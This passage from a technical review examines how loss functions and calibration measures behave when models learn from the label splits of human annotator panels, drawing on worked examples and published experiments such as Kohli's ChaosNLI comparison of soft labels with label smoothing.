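On a yes/no item, total variation, Manhattan distance, Euclidean distance and Wasserstein distance are all proportional to |q − s|, the gap between the predicted share q and the panel's observed share s. Predicting the median of s across possible panels minimises the expected gap. When 10% of people say "unsafe", 59% of five-person panels contain no "unsafe" votes, so the median is zero. Predicting 0% therefore gives a lower expected total variation (0.100) than predicting the true 10% (0.118).

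This happens because the gradient of an absolute gap has the same size whether the gap is 10 points or 50. Out of 1,000 such panels, about 590 have a soft label below 10% and 410 have one above it, so at a prediction of 10% the 590 outweigh the 410, and training lowers the prediction. With cross-entropy, the gradient grows with the gap. The labels of the 410 panels are further from 10% on average, which offsets their smaller number, and the two groups balance exactly at 10%.

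The best prediction is zero dissent whenever more than half of all panels contain no dissenters. For panels of three, this happens when fewer than 21% of people dissent. The threshold falls to 13% for panels of five, 7% for panels of ten, and 0.7% for panels of 100. The best prediction can also be too high. If 10% of people dissent and each panel has seven annotators, the median panel has one dissenter, so the best prediction is 14%.

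With one label per item, the best prediction is always the majority label. In fact, every distance that obeys the triangle inequality has this flaw. Suppose 90% of the population says "safe", and write d for the distance. A prediction q has an expected distance from one random label of

0.9 × d(safe, q) + 0.1 × d(unsafe, q).

This expected score is at least 0.1 × [d(safe, q) + d(unsafe, q)]. By the triangle inequality, that is at least 0.1 × d(safe, unsafe), which is the expected score for predicting "safe" with certainty, so no other prediction can beat it. The same argument works with any number of labels if more than half the population chooses one of them. Rizzi and colleagues counted the triangle inequality as a point in favour of a measure. It may be one for comparing finished distributions, but in training on single labels it makes certainty about the majority label an optimal prediction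 even when the population is split.

### Jensen-Shannon divergence

This argument doesn't cover JSD without the square root, which breaks the triangle inequality, but JSD is still biased. With one label per item and a population share p for "yes", setting the derivative of the expected JSD to zero gives

p ln((1 + q)/q) = (1 − p) ln((2 − q)/(1 − q)).

The true split, q = p, solves this equation only when p is 0.5. A true share of 0.6 becomes 0.663, 0.7 becomes 0.817, 0.8 becomes 0.941, and 0.9 becomes 0.998. The distortion is mild near an even split, but a 10% minority shrinks to 0.2%.

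For a panel with soft label s, the derivative of JSD with respect to q is half the difference between the log-odds of q and the log-odds of the midpoint between q and s, where the log-odds of x is ln(x/(1 − x)). When the true share is 10%, averaging this derivative over the possible results of a five-person panel and setting the average to zero gives q = 5.7%. For moderately large panels, the error is roughly (2p − 1)/(4m), where p is the true share and m is the panel size, so doubling the panel roughly halves the error.

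| Training loss | 1 label | 5 labels | 10 labels | 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, soft Brier, Cramér | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| JSD | 0.2% | 5.7% | 7.8% | 9.8% |
| Total variation, Manhattan, Euclidean, Wasserstein | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |

*Best single prediction for many similar yes/no items when 10% of the population says "unsafe".*

With 10 labels per item, the best prediction under total variation matches the population split exactly, because one dissenter in ten is a possible panel result. With 15 labels, the best prediction falls to 6.7%. The Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of JSD, does worse than JSD because it favours 0% with five labels as well as with one.

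The same bias affects test scores. If researchers use total variation to evaluate finished models against five-person panels, a model that predicts no dissent will tend to beat one that predicts the population split correctly. Soft accuracy is one minus total variation, so it has the same problem. The effect is small with ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels per item.

### Wasserstein's wrong minimum and the Cramér repair

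Bellemare and colleagues want three properties from a loss on ordered outcomes: unbiased sample gradients, the scale sensitivity described earlier, and sum invariance, which means that adding the same independent random amount to both outcomes never increases the distance between their distributions. KL divergence has unbiased sample gradients but is not scale sensitive. Wasserstein distance is scale sensitive and sum invariant, but its sample gradients are biased.

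Their first theorem describes three failures of Wasserstein distance. The prediction that minimises it can differ from the true split. For example, with six annotators, a true 60% becomes 67%. The minimising prediction can also be completely certain about an item on which people disagree. With five annotators, a true 90% becomes 100%. Finally, for any panel size, there is a population and a prediction for which the average gradient is off by at least 0.27, when the correct gradient has size 1.

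Larger panels confine the third failure to rarer opinions. The example in its proof uses a dissenting share of 1/m for a panel of m annotators, so it concerns 20% dissent with five annotators and 1% dissent with 100. Another theorem in the paper shows that, for any fixed population, the gradient converges to the correct one as the panel grows.

On an ordered scale, the expected Wasserstein distance is lowest when each predicted cumulative share equals its median across panels. If a population splits 60/20/10/10, like the panel in the earlier harm example, 90% of its ratings are moderate or lower, but the median of that share across five-person panels is 100%. The best prediction is then 60/20/20/0, the same as model C's, with no severe ratings.

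Cramér distance squares the gaps between cumulative shares, which makes the average, rather than the median, the best prediction. Bellemare and colleagues prove that the square is the only power of these gaps that gives unbiased gradients. Cramér distance also has the other two properties, and they recommend it as a replacement.

They first tested this on a made-up distribution over the outcomes 0, 1 and 10, using a model that had to give 1 and 10 the same probability. When they trained it on Wasserstein distance with one draw per update, the model put most of its probability on 0. Even measured by Wasserstein distance, it ended up further from the target than a model that minimised KL divergence. A model that minimised Cramér distance ended up much closer to the target than the KL model.

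They then trained small neural networks to predict a song's year as a distribution over the 90 years from 1922 to 2011. Each song comes with one year, so this is the one-label case. Training on Cramér distance gave the lowest root mean squared error, 8.89 years. It also gave a lower Wasserstein score than training on Wasserstein distance directly, but a slightly worse log-likelihood than KL training. The experiment shows the bias harming a real model that has to generalise from single labels, though it doesn't test human disagreement, because each song has one correct year.

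### When the bias matters

All these results assume that the model fits one prediction to many panels. That happens when it generalises, treating similar items alike because it can't tell them apart or because training prevents it from fitting each one separately. The panels then act as one large sample, and the loss determines whether the model learns their average, their median or something in between.

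A network with enough capacity can instead memorise the soft label of every training item. Every divergence is lowest when the prediction equals the soft label, so all the losses have the same optimum on those items. The network then predicts 0% for most items in the example and 20% or 40% for the others, reproducing the panels' sampling error. Choosing a proper loss doesn't prevent this. Real networks fall between the two extremes, and the experiments discussed later, which vary the panel size, show how much the difference matters in practice.

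Large panels remove the bias only if the model can distinguish items with different population splits. Suppose that for 60% of items nobody would answer "unsafe", for the other 40% half the population would, and the model can't tell the two groups apart. Minimising cross-entropy makes the model predict the average, 20% unsafe. Minimising total variation still makes it predict 0%, and minimising JSD about 13%, even if every panel contains the whole population.

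Because a proper loss works with one label per item, a fixed labelling budget can go towards more items instead of larger panels. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) compared these options for language models that judge which of two chatbot answers is better, using either 50,000 pairs with one label each or 5,000 pairs with ten labels each. For the single labels, they used reinforcement learning with rewards based on the Brier score or the logarithm. They proved that the best policy reports the population's preference, except that the logarithmic version clips it at the extremes. For the ten-label pairs, they trained the model to write out the observed split in the labels.

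Gemma-2-9B had a mean squared error of 0.076 with the Brier reward, against 0.097 when trained on the ten-label pairs. With Qwen-2.5-7B, the Brier reward lowered the error from 0.114 to 0.089. The logarithmic reward did less well, and with Qwen its error of 0.119 was slightly worse than the ten-label method's. The training method differed as well as the labels, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the number of items. The labels came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing randomly chosen personas, and real annotators may vary in different ways.

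### The sampling-noise floor

A model that knows the population split exactly still gets an imperfect score against a finite panel. For the soft Brier score, the size of this floor follows from writing each gap as

q − s = (q − p) − (s − p).

The first part is the model's real error, and the second is the panel's sampling error, which averages zero. After squaring and averaging over panels, the cross term disappears. The sampling error for each label has variance p_i(1 − p_i)/m, and these variances add up to (1 − Σp²)/m. So

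expected score = Σ(q − p)² + (1 − Σp²)/m.

For the 60/20/10/10 population, the floor is 0.58/m. Models A, B and C all had a real error of 0.02. Against panels of 100, they would score about 0.026 on average, and a perfect model would score 0.006. Against panels of five, the scores would be 0.136 and 0.116. Most of the 0.136 comes from the small panel, so someone who saw only that score might wrongly conclude that the models were poor.

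Nobody knows p, but the labels themselves give an unbiased estimate of the floor. The average of 1 − Σs² is (1 − Σp²) × (m − 1)/m, because a small panel looks more unanimous than the population. Dividing 1 − Σs² by m − 1 instead of m corrects for this, so the estimate is

(1 − Σs²)/(m − 1).

The estimated floor equals the proportion of annotator pairs who disagree, divided by the panel size. If one person in a panel of five dissents, 4 of the 10 pairs disagree, and the estimated floor is 0.4/5 = 0.08. A prediction of 90/10 has a raw score of 0.02 on that item, so subtracting the floor gives a corrected score of −0.06. Negative scores on single items are normal, and only the average over many items is informative. The estimate needs at least two labels per item, because disagreement can't be measured from one label.

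The correction depends only on the labels, so it subtracts the same amount from every model tested on the same items and can't change their ranking. Even without it, the model with the smaller real error gets the better raw score on average, though chance can still swap two close models on a small test set. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) derives the two-outcome version of the correction for a related task, predicting how often a language model will answer a question correctly, with repeated answers from the model in place of the panel. In its tests with smaller samples drawn from 200 answers per question, scores and rankings were stable by 100 answers, and often with fewer.

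The floor does matter when comparing scores between groups of items with different panel sizes. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) had language models predict how American demographic groups would answer survey questions. Unusual combinations such as Black Republicans seemed hardest to simulate, but they also had the fewest real respondents, so their observed answers were the noisiest. The extra difficulty disappeared after the researchers subtracted the expected noise, and it was also absent among groups with at least 100 respondents.

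The formula for the floor assumes that annotators answer independently. If four of the five annotators copied the first one's label, the real floor would be five times as high as the formula gives, and the estimate would be zero because no pair would disagree. Proper scores are less affected by this problem. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues show that theirs still favour the true distribution when the observations depend on each other, as long as each one comes from that distribution.

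### Why other floors are harder to remove

Every Bregman divergence separates into a floor plus the model's real error, as *A Cramér-Rao Type Bound for Bayesian Risk with Bregman Loss* (2020) sets out. Absolute distances don't. Rennard and Xypolopoulos give an approximate floor for total variation:

½ √(2/(πm)) × Σ √(p_i(1 − p_i)).

For a population divided evenly among four answers, this is about 0.15 with 20 respondents and 0.07 with 100. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so halving it takes four times as many respondents, while halving the soft Brier floor takes only twice as many.

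Subtracting this floor doesn't fix the ranking. In the five-person example, the floor is 0.118, the expected total variation of a perfect model. The model that predicts no dissent scores 0.100, so after the subtraction it gets −0.018 and still beats the perfect model, which gets zero. Rennard and Xypolopoulos accept an approximate correction for their accuracy figures, but they use squared distances to measure how distinctive groups of different sizes are, because the correction is exact for squared distances.

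KL divergence is in between. Its floor is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect rankings, but no formula can estimate that floor without bias from a finite panel. The floor is the average amount by which the panel's entropy falls below the population's, roughly (K − 1)/(2m) nats for K labels and m annotators. In the 10% example with five annotators, this approximation gives 0.100, and the true value is 0.106. The average of anything calculated from m labels is a polynomial in the population shares, of degree at most m. Since 1 − Σp² has degree two, two labels are enough to estimate it without bias. Entropy contains logarithms and isn't a polynomial, so no finite panel is enough. Cross-entropy avoids the problem because it doesn't use the panel's entropy, and its average doesn't depend on panel size.

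The shortfall becomes serious with three or so annotators per item, as in many datasets. If a population splits 60/40, its entropy is 0.97 bits, but three-person panels average only 0.66 because 28% of them are unanimous. The Miller-Madow correction adds back the approximate shortfall, raising the average to 0.90 if both labels are known to be possible. With so few annotators, an item may look uncontested even though the population is divided, which complicates any test of whether a model can identify the items that divide people.

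Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, shows how much conclusions can depend on the correction. GoEmotions, a dataset of short texts labelled by emotion, has an average of 3.4 annotators per text. Inoshita grouped the emotions into seven classes and estimated the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve when judged against a randomly chosen annotator. The estimate was 25.8% using the raw label shares and 39.1% using NSB, a Bayesian method designed for very small samples. A third method, which estimates each text's split partly from patterns in the rest of the dataset, gave a result between these two with seven classes but not with a coarser grouping.

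Estimates of the unavoidable share of an existing classifier's errors ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the estimator. The top figure is impossible because the classifier would have to beat the best achievable result. The only claim that held under every estimator was that at least about a third of the errors were unavoidable. Inoshita also divides each text's annotators into two groups, estimating the limit from one and scoring the classifier against the other. Without this split, a chance agreement among three annotators would make the text look easy and also count as the correct answer.

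## Measuring calibration when annotators disagree

A weather forecast is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Machine-learning researchers check classifiers the same way, by measuring how often labels predicted with 70% probability are right. But when 62% of annotators choose entailment and 38% choose something else, "right" could mean agreeing with the majority, as it does in the standard measure, or agreeing with a randomly chosen annotator.

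### Expected calibration error and its flaw

To compute expected calibration error (ECE), a researcher takes the model's highest probability for each item, known as its confidence, and sorts the items into bins by confidence, such as 0.6 to 0.7 and 0.7 to 0.8. Within each bin, the researcher compares the average confidence with the accuracy, which is the share of items whose top predicted label matches the majority label. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of items in each bin:

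ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of items in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a model has an average confidence of 0.95 on 100 items and gets 90 right, and an average confidence of 0.65 on another 100 and gets 70 right. Both gaps are 0.05, so ECE is 0.05, even though the model is overconfident on the first group and underconfident on the second.

Suppose annotators split 62/25/13 on each of 100 sentence pairs, and a model predicts exactly that split every time. Entailment is always the majority label, so the model's accuracy is 100% and its confidence is 62%. Its ECE is 0.38, which makes it look badly underconfident. A model that predicted 100% entailment would get a perfect ECE of zero.

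Baan and colleagues demonstrated the flaw on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, using an "oracle" that predicts each pair's 100-person split exactly. Its ECE was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a language model they had trained on single labels. Since the oracle's top label always matches the majority, its ECE is one minus its average confidence. The 0.25 is therefore the average share of annotators who disagreed with the majority, not any error by the oracle. A variant called classwise ECE, which checks the probability of every label instead of only the top one, has the same flaw because it also uses majority labels. The oracle's classwise ECE was 0.16, and RoBERTa's was 0.10.

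This objection to ECE applies only when the disagreement is legitimate. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) studies the opposite case, in which every item has one true label and annotators make mistakes. It warns that adjusting a model towards the annotators' level of agreement can then worsen its calibration to the true label. If a scan does show a tumour and a third of readers miss it, a model that assigns a 67% probability to a tumour is reproducing their errors.

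When annotators legitimately disagree, one option is to keep ECE but change the labels it treats as correct. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) compute "true-label ECE" by drawing one annotator's label at random for each item, measuring ECE against those labels, and averaging over 100 draws. Under this measure, a model that assigns 62% confidence to its answer when 62% of annotators agree with it is calibrated.

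The two versions of ECE can move in opposite directions. Tao and colleagues built an artificial dataset with three groups of points, where annotators agreed on two groups and split 70/30 on the third. They used majority labels to train a small network and then to apply temperature scaling, which divides the trained network's raw scores by one fitted number. Ordinary ECE fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, while true-label ECE rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. The fitted number was 0.62, and dividing by a number below one makes predictions more confident, including those for the group on which annotators disagreed.

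Randomness in the labels gives true-label ECE its own noise floor. If a bin holds 100 items and the model correctly assigns each one 62% confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy still averages about 4 percentage points. Comparing the model's confidence directly with the share of annotators who chose the label avoids this extra noise.

### Three measures for single items

Baan and colleagues propose comparing the prediction with the human split on each item, without bins. They define three measures, written here with q for the prediction, s for the soft label and H for entropy:

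- The distribution error is the total variation between the two splits, ½ Σ |q_i − s_i|.
- The entropy error is H(q) − H(s), which is negative when the model is more certain than the panel.
- The ranking score is the proportion of items on which the model puts all the labels in the same order as the panel.

The earlier classifier predicted 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 for a panel that split 62/25/13. Its distribution error is 0.22 and its entropy error is −0.55 bits, but it ranks the labels correctly. Measuring distribution, entropy and ranking separately distinguishes mistakes that ECE combines or fails to detect.

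Baan and colleagues used them to examine a claim that temperature scaling brings models closer to human splits. They chose a temperature of 2.0 because it gave the lowest ECE on the test items themselves, so the results show roughly the best that temperature scaling could do on ECE.

| SNLI part of ChaosNLI | RoBERTa | RoBERTa after temperature scaling | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
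| ECE | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Ranking score | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Average size of entropy error | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Average distribution error | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

ECE fell by almost 80%, but the average distribution error fell by only about 15%. Accuracy and the ranking score could not change, because dividing all the raw scores by the same positive number does not change their order.

The earlier classifier shows why the improvement was so small. Its raw scores were 3, 1 and 0, and halving them changes the prediction from 84/11/4 to 63/23/14, which nearly matches the panel that split 62/25/13. But if another pair has the same raw scores and a unanimous panel, halving the scores increases the distribution error from 0.16 to 0.37. Baan and colleagues found both effects in their data. Temperature scaling left fewer items with very large errors, but also fewer with almost none. In one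 of their models, the average entropy error went from −0.26 to +0.12, so the model went from too certain to too uncertain.

To judge how good a distribution error of 0.22 is, the researchers built two reference "classifiers" by drawing 20 of the 100 votes for each pair. A sample of 20 from a panel split 62/25/13 is typically about 0.10 away from the full split. The errors of the two references were distributed almost identically, with a KL divergence of 0.004 between them. The KL divergence from a reference to RoBERTa was 0.688 before temperature scaling and 0.611 after it. By this standard, the scaled model's errors were still far from those of a small human panel, even though its ECE was 0.03.

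Baan and colleagues also call their distribution error a proper scoring rule, which total variation isn't.

### What a low average can hide

In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) keeps the bins but replaces majority labels with human shares. For each label, Kohli bins the items by the model's probability for that label, then compares each bin's average prediction with its average human share. Distribution ECE is the average gap across the labels. The oracle scores zero, as it should.

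But a model can also score zero without distinguishing between items. Suppose that for half the items, 90% of people answer "safe", and for the other half, 50% do. The table compares a model that always predicts 70% with an overconfident model that can distinguish the two kinds of item.

| | Clear items (90% safe) | Contested items (50% safe) | Distribution ECE | Average total variation | Average KL |
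|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant model | predicts 70% | predicts 70% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Overconfident model | predicts 99% | predicts 85% | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The constant model scores best on every measure, but it's useless for picking out contested items to send to a human reviewer. The overconfident model would pick them out perfectly. It is also easy to repair by replacing 99% with 90% and 85% with 50%, while no such adjustment can help the constant model.

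Entropy correlation measures the ability that these averages miss. It is the correlation, across items, between the entropy of the model's prediction and the entropy of the panel's split. A value of 1 means the model's uncertainty rises linearly with human disagreement, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The overconfident model scores 1. The correlation is undefined for the constant model because its entropy never varies.

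Entropy correlation can't replace a distance, though, because it ignores how large the model's uncertainty is and which label people chose. If the overconfident model swapped "safe" and "unsafe" on every item, its entropy correlation would still be 1.

Models trained on single labels pick up some of this information. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, tested eight image classifiers on CIFAR-10H and on FER+, a set of face photographs that up to ten people had sorted by expression. Rank correlations between model and annotator entropy were between 0.24 and 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and between 0.42 and 0.55 on FER+. Singh and Pakrashi emphasise that on 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H images, all eight models chose the same label though the annotators were divided. That figure overstates the problem, because each image had about 51 annotators and a single stray click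 counts as division.

### Splitting the soft Brier score

Decomposing the soft Brier score can separate a model's calibration from its ability to distinguish items. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits the method to Murphy, who showed in 1973 that the Brier score of a set of forecasts splits into reliability, resolution and uncertainty.

The version for human splits works one label at a time. Put all the items with the same prediction q into one bin, and write s̄ for their average human share. The average squared error in the bin is

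(q − s̄)² + the variance of the human shares within the bin.

The variance within bins equals the total variance across all items minus the variance between the bins' averages. Averaging over the bins and adding up the labels therefore gives

soft Brier score = reliability − resolution + total variance.

Reliability is the average of (q − s̄)², so lower is better. Resolution is the variance between bins, so higher is better, and it is zero for a constant prediction. In the safe/unsafe example, the total variance is 0.08. The constant model's reliability and resolution are both 0, so its score is 0.08. The overconfident model has a reliability of 0.131 and the maximum resolution of 0.08, so its score is 0.131.

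For ordinary yes/no outcomes, *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows that resolution equals the variance of the recalibrated predictions, where each prediction is replaced by the frequency observed in its bin. Perfect recalibration removes the reliability term and does not change resolution. The overconfident model would then score 0.08 − 0.08 = 0, and the constant model would stay at 0.08.

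The total variance measures how much the splits differ between items. Kohli's name for it, "irreducible human disagreement variance", is misleading. The term is fixed for a given dataset, but a perfect model's resolution cancels it completely. It would also be large if every panel were unanimous but different panels chose different labels.

### Kohli's comparison on ChaosNLI

Kohli used these measures to test whether a model learns anything from human soft labels that it couldn't learn from label smoothing, a cheaper method that moves a fixed amount of probability off the majority label. With strength α and three labels, each target gives α/3 to every label and the remaining 1 − α to the majority label. At α = 0.3, every item has the target 80/10/10, whether its panel was unanimous or split evenly. Smoothing costs nothing once the majority labels exist, so if it worked as well as soft labels,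 there would be no reason to pay for 100 annotators.

Kohli used DeBERTa-v3-base, a language model with 86 million parameters that was already trained on natural language inference. Kohli divided ChaosNLI's 3,113 sentence pairs into 2,179 for training, 467 for validation and 467 for testing, then trained separate copies on majority labels, on smoothed labels at five strengths, and on the 100-person label splits using KL divergence. The table gives averages over five training runs of each version with different random seeds.

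| Training labels | ECE | Distribution ECE | Soft Brier | KL | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.036 | 0.090 | 0.118 | 0.226 | 0.487 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.05 | 0.047 | 0.077 | 0.109 | 0.199 | 0.489 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.1 | 0.049 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.487 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.2 | 0.077 | 0.052 | 0.098 | 0.175 | 0.483 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.3 | 0.099 | 0.050 | 0.095 | 0.177 | 0.460 |
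| Smoothed, α = 0.5 | 0.201 | 0.068 | 0.103 | 0.201 | 0.446 |
| Soft | 0.098 | 0.031 | 0.079 | 0.136 | 0.643 |

ECE ranks the majority-label model first, but every measure that uses the full human split ranks the soft-label model first. ECE also gives almost the same score to the soft-label model and the model smoothed at α = 0.3, although only the soft-label model had learned anything about individual panels. Accuracy was 77.8% with soft labels and 76.9% with majority labels, a difference that could be chance.

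Smoothing closed more than half of the gap in KL divergence between models trained on majority labels and those trained on soft labels, because making an overconfident model less certain moves its predictions closer to most panels' label distributions. It did not meaningfully improve entropy correlation, which stayed at or below the majority-label level except for a negligible rise at α = 0.05. At a given α, every smoothed target has the same entropy, whether or not annotators disagree on the item.

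### Clear and contested items

Kohli then divided the test pairs into three roughly equal groups by the entropy of the human split and computed the average KL divergence for each.

| Training labels | Low entropy | Medium | High entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.3 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.5 | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Soft | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

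The model with the heaviest smoothing, which was trained on a 67/17/17 target, did best on the most contested pairs and by far the worst on the clearest ones. A model that reproduced this target exactly would have a KL divergence of 0.23 from an evenly divided panel and 0.41 from a unanimous one. With an 80/10/10 target, the divergences would be 0.51 and 0.22.

This is a good reason to report results by level of disagreement. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* similarly separates unanimous images from all the others. Based on Kohli's figures, someone who tested only on highly contested items could conclude that heavy smoothing beats real annotations.

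### Where the Brier improvement came from

| Training labels | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.033 | 0.160 | 0.247 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.3 | 0.012 | 0.161 | 0.247 |
| Soft | 0.005 | 0.171 | 0.247 |

The three parts add up to slightly more than the soft Brier scores in the main comparison because predictions within a bin are similar but not identical. Switching from majority to soft labels improves the total by 0.039, of which 0.028 comes from reliability and 0.011 from resolution. So about 70% of the gain comes from better calibration, and smoothing also achieves much of that calibration improvement.

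Kohli says that resolution measures what entropy correlation captures, and that a model with the same uncertainty on every item has a resolution near zero. The results contradict this, since the smoothed model's resolution was 0.161. Resolution is high whenever a model can distinguish items that most people call entailment from items that most people call contradiction, even if it can't identify the contested ones. All three models could make that distinction. The decomposition and entropy correlation both show that only soft labels improved the sorting of items, but resolution improved only slightly.

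### Checks on the result

The soft-label model was trained with KL divergence as its loss, which might favour it in this comparison. However, the test pairs never appeared in training, and no model was trained on entropy correlation or the soft Brier score. As a further check, Kohli built training labels from 80 of the 100 votes on each pair and scored the models against the other 20. The soft-label model had a KL divergence of 0.171, compared with 0.212 for the better of two smoothed models, and an entropy correlation of 0.577, compared with 0.417.

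All these scores are worse than in the main comparison, mostly because 20 votes make a noisier reference than 100. By the earlier approximation, the floor for KL divergence rises from 0.01 to 0.05. The soft-label model's score rose by 0.035, close to the expected 0.04.

Kohli describes the 20 as held-out annotators, but ChaosNLI publishes only vote counts, so the experiment held out votes rather than people. The same person may have supplied a training vote on one pair and a test vote on another. The check shows that the result holds with a smaller reference panel, but not whether it would hold for a different population.

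The gap in entropy correlation also appeared in other models. For RoBERTa-large (355 million parameters), the correlation was 0.353 with majority labels, at most 0.366 with smoothing, and 0.615 with soft labels. Kohli also tried DeBERTa without its earlier training in natural language inference, in case that training had favoured one kind of label. The correlation was then 0.280 with majority labels, at most 0.322 with smoothing, and 0.497 with soft labels. Across three ways of dividing the data, soft labels beat the best smoothing on KL divergence, soft Brier score and entropy correlation in all nine runs, but on distribution ECE in only six.

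### How many annotators the model needs

Kohli next trained DeBERTa on soft labels from smaller panels, made by sampling between 3 and 50 of the 100 votes on each training pair. The test labels always came from all 100 votes. The last two columns of the table show what share of the improvement from majority labels to full soft labels each panel size achieved.

| Votes per training pair | KL | Entropy correlation | Share of KL gain | Share of entropy-correlation gain |
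|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label only | 0.232 | 0.482 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.154 | 0.569 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 0.149 | 0.588 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 0.144 | 0.608 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 0.140 | 0.633 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 0.137 | 0.648 | 98% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.135 | 0.652 | 100% | 100% |

The model learned far more about how annotators split from three raw votes per pair than from a majority label. This fits the theory of proper scoring rules. But with only 2,179 pairs, some sampling noise remains, and it worsens entropy correlation more than KL divergence.

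Kohli's explanation is that KL divergence depends mainly on the majority label's share, which a few votes estimate fairly well, while entropy also depends on the smaller shares. With three votes and three labels, a panel's entropy can only be 0, 0.92 or 1.58 bits. Kohli found that entropy from three votes had a correlation of only 0.44 with entropy from all 100 votes. The correlation was 0.74 for ten votes and 0.85 for 20.

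The percentages depend partly on the scale of each measure, but this doesn't explain the difference. Taking the square root of KL divergence, for example, would only lower the 81% for three votes to 78%. The lag in entropy correlation was statistically significant up to 20 votes and disappeared by 50. RoBERTa-large showed a similar lag, as did a smaller experiment on chatbot safety ratings.

Part of the lag at three votes comes from labels that nobody in the small panel happened to choose. Kohli tried adding a third of a vote to every label before calculating the shares, so that three votes for entailment became 83/8/8 instead of 100/0/0. In runs with a single model seed, this narrowed the difference between the two measures at three votes from 27 percentage points to 15. With ten votes, it brought KL divergence to 0.137, almost level with the 0.136 from 100 votes in the same runs, while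 entropy correlation reached 0.617, still short of the 0.640 from 100 votes. Adding a whole vote to every label in three-vote panels made both measures worse than no smoothing.

The thresholds are rough guides to a labelling budget. Kohli reduced only the training panels and kept all 100 votes on the validation pairs used to decide when to stop training, so a project with small panels throughout might do worse. Kohli also kept the number of pairs fixed, so the experiment doesn't show whether 20 votes on each of 2,179 pairs would work better than three votes on each of about 14,500, which would cost about the same.

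### Whether the result carries over to other tasks

Kohli's main evidence comes from one task, with sentence pairs that Nie and colleagues chose because people disagreed about them. Both models are small encoders, which read a text and output label scores. Kohli leaves larger models that generate text for future work.

In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) obtained a much less encouraging result with the same DeBERTa model on Instagram comments. They trained models to predict how five annotators split over whether each of 9,553 bullying comments was mild, moderate or severe. Training on these splits instead of majority labels reduced the average total variation from 0.318 to 0.233. But the correlation between the model's confidence and the entropy of the annotators' ratings was only 0.117, practically the same as the 0.116 for a model trained on majority labels.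 Ranking comments by the model's entropy put a contested comment above a clear one 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Small panels explain some of the difference from Kohli's result, because entropy calculated from five votes is very noisy. Going by Kohli's figures for three and ten votes, noise of that size would reduce a correlation of 0.64 to between 0.28 and 0.47, which is still far above 0.117. Perhaps the wording of an insult contains few clues about whether people will disagree over its severity. The models did worst on unanimous comments, with a soft Brier score of 0.32 to 0.34, and best on three-to-two splits, with 0.06 to 0.07. A model that gave nearly every comment a similar, moderately uncertain prediction would produce the same pattern.

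## Training comparisons on text

Kohli changed the training labels but kept essentially the same loss, so those experiments can't show whether cross-entropy was a good choice. Other researchers have kept the model fixed and changed the loss, the labels or both. In the broadest comparison, training with cross-entropy on every annotator's label ranks at or near the top, usually even when the test score is a measure that served as another model's training loss.

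### Early experiments with soft losses

*A Case for Soft Loss Functions* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2020) tested soft-label cross-entropy on two image datasets and one text task. The text task was part-of-speech tagging, or marking each word of a tweet as a noun, a verb and so on. Each word had about five votes.

| Training labels | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
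| Expert's single label | 89.2% | 3.34 | 0.41 |
| Majority label | 77.9% | 2.58 | 0.52 |
| Soft label | 80.0% | 1.67 | 0.67 |

Expert labels gave by far the best accuracy and the worst match to the crowd. Soft labels beat majority labels on all three scores.

For this task, Uma and colleagues made the soft labels by putting the vote counts through a softmax instead of using plain vote shares. The softmax gives some probability to labels that nobody chose. With 17 possible tags, five votes out of five become about 90% for the chosen tag and 0.6% for each of the others. This helps when panels are small, because on 11% of the words no annotator had picked the correct tag. Accuracy was 80.0% with softmax and 79.0% with plain shares.

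On CIFAR-10H, training on a softmax of the vote counts did worse than training on plain vote shares, at 65.5% against 66.6%. The exponential turns a lead of a few votes into near certainty, so with about 51 votes per image, the softmax almost reproduces the majority label. Training on majority labels gave nearly the same result, 65.7%.

In *Beyond Black & White*, Fornaciari, Plank and colleagues (2021) trained networks with one output for the correct label and an auxiliary output for the soft label, which is the distribution of annotators' labels. Training minimised the sum of the two losses. They tried forward KL, reverse KL and cross-entropy as the loss for the auxiliary output. Adding this output improved accuracy in every comparison. When the task was to decide whether a stem belongs to a word and the main output learned from majority labels, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 73.2% with forward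 KL, 74.4% with cross-entropy and 77.5% with reverse KL.

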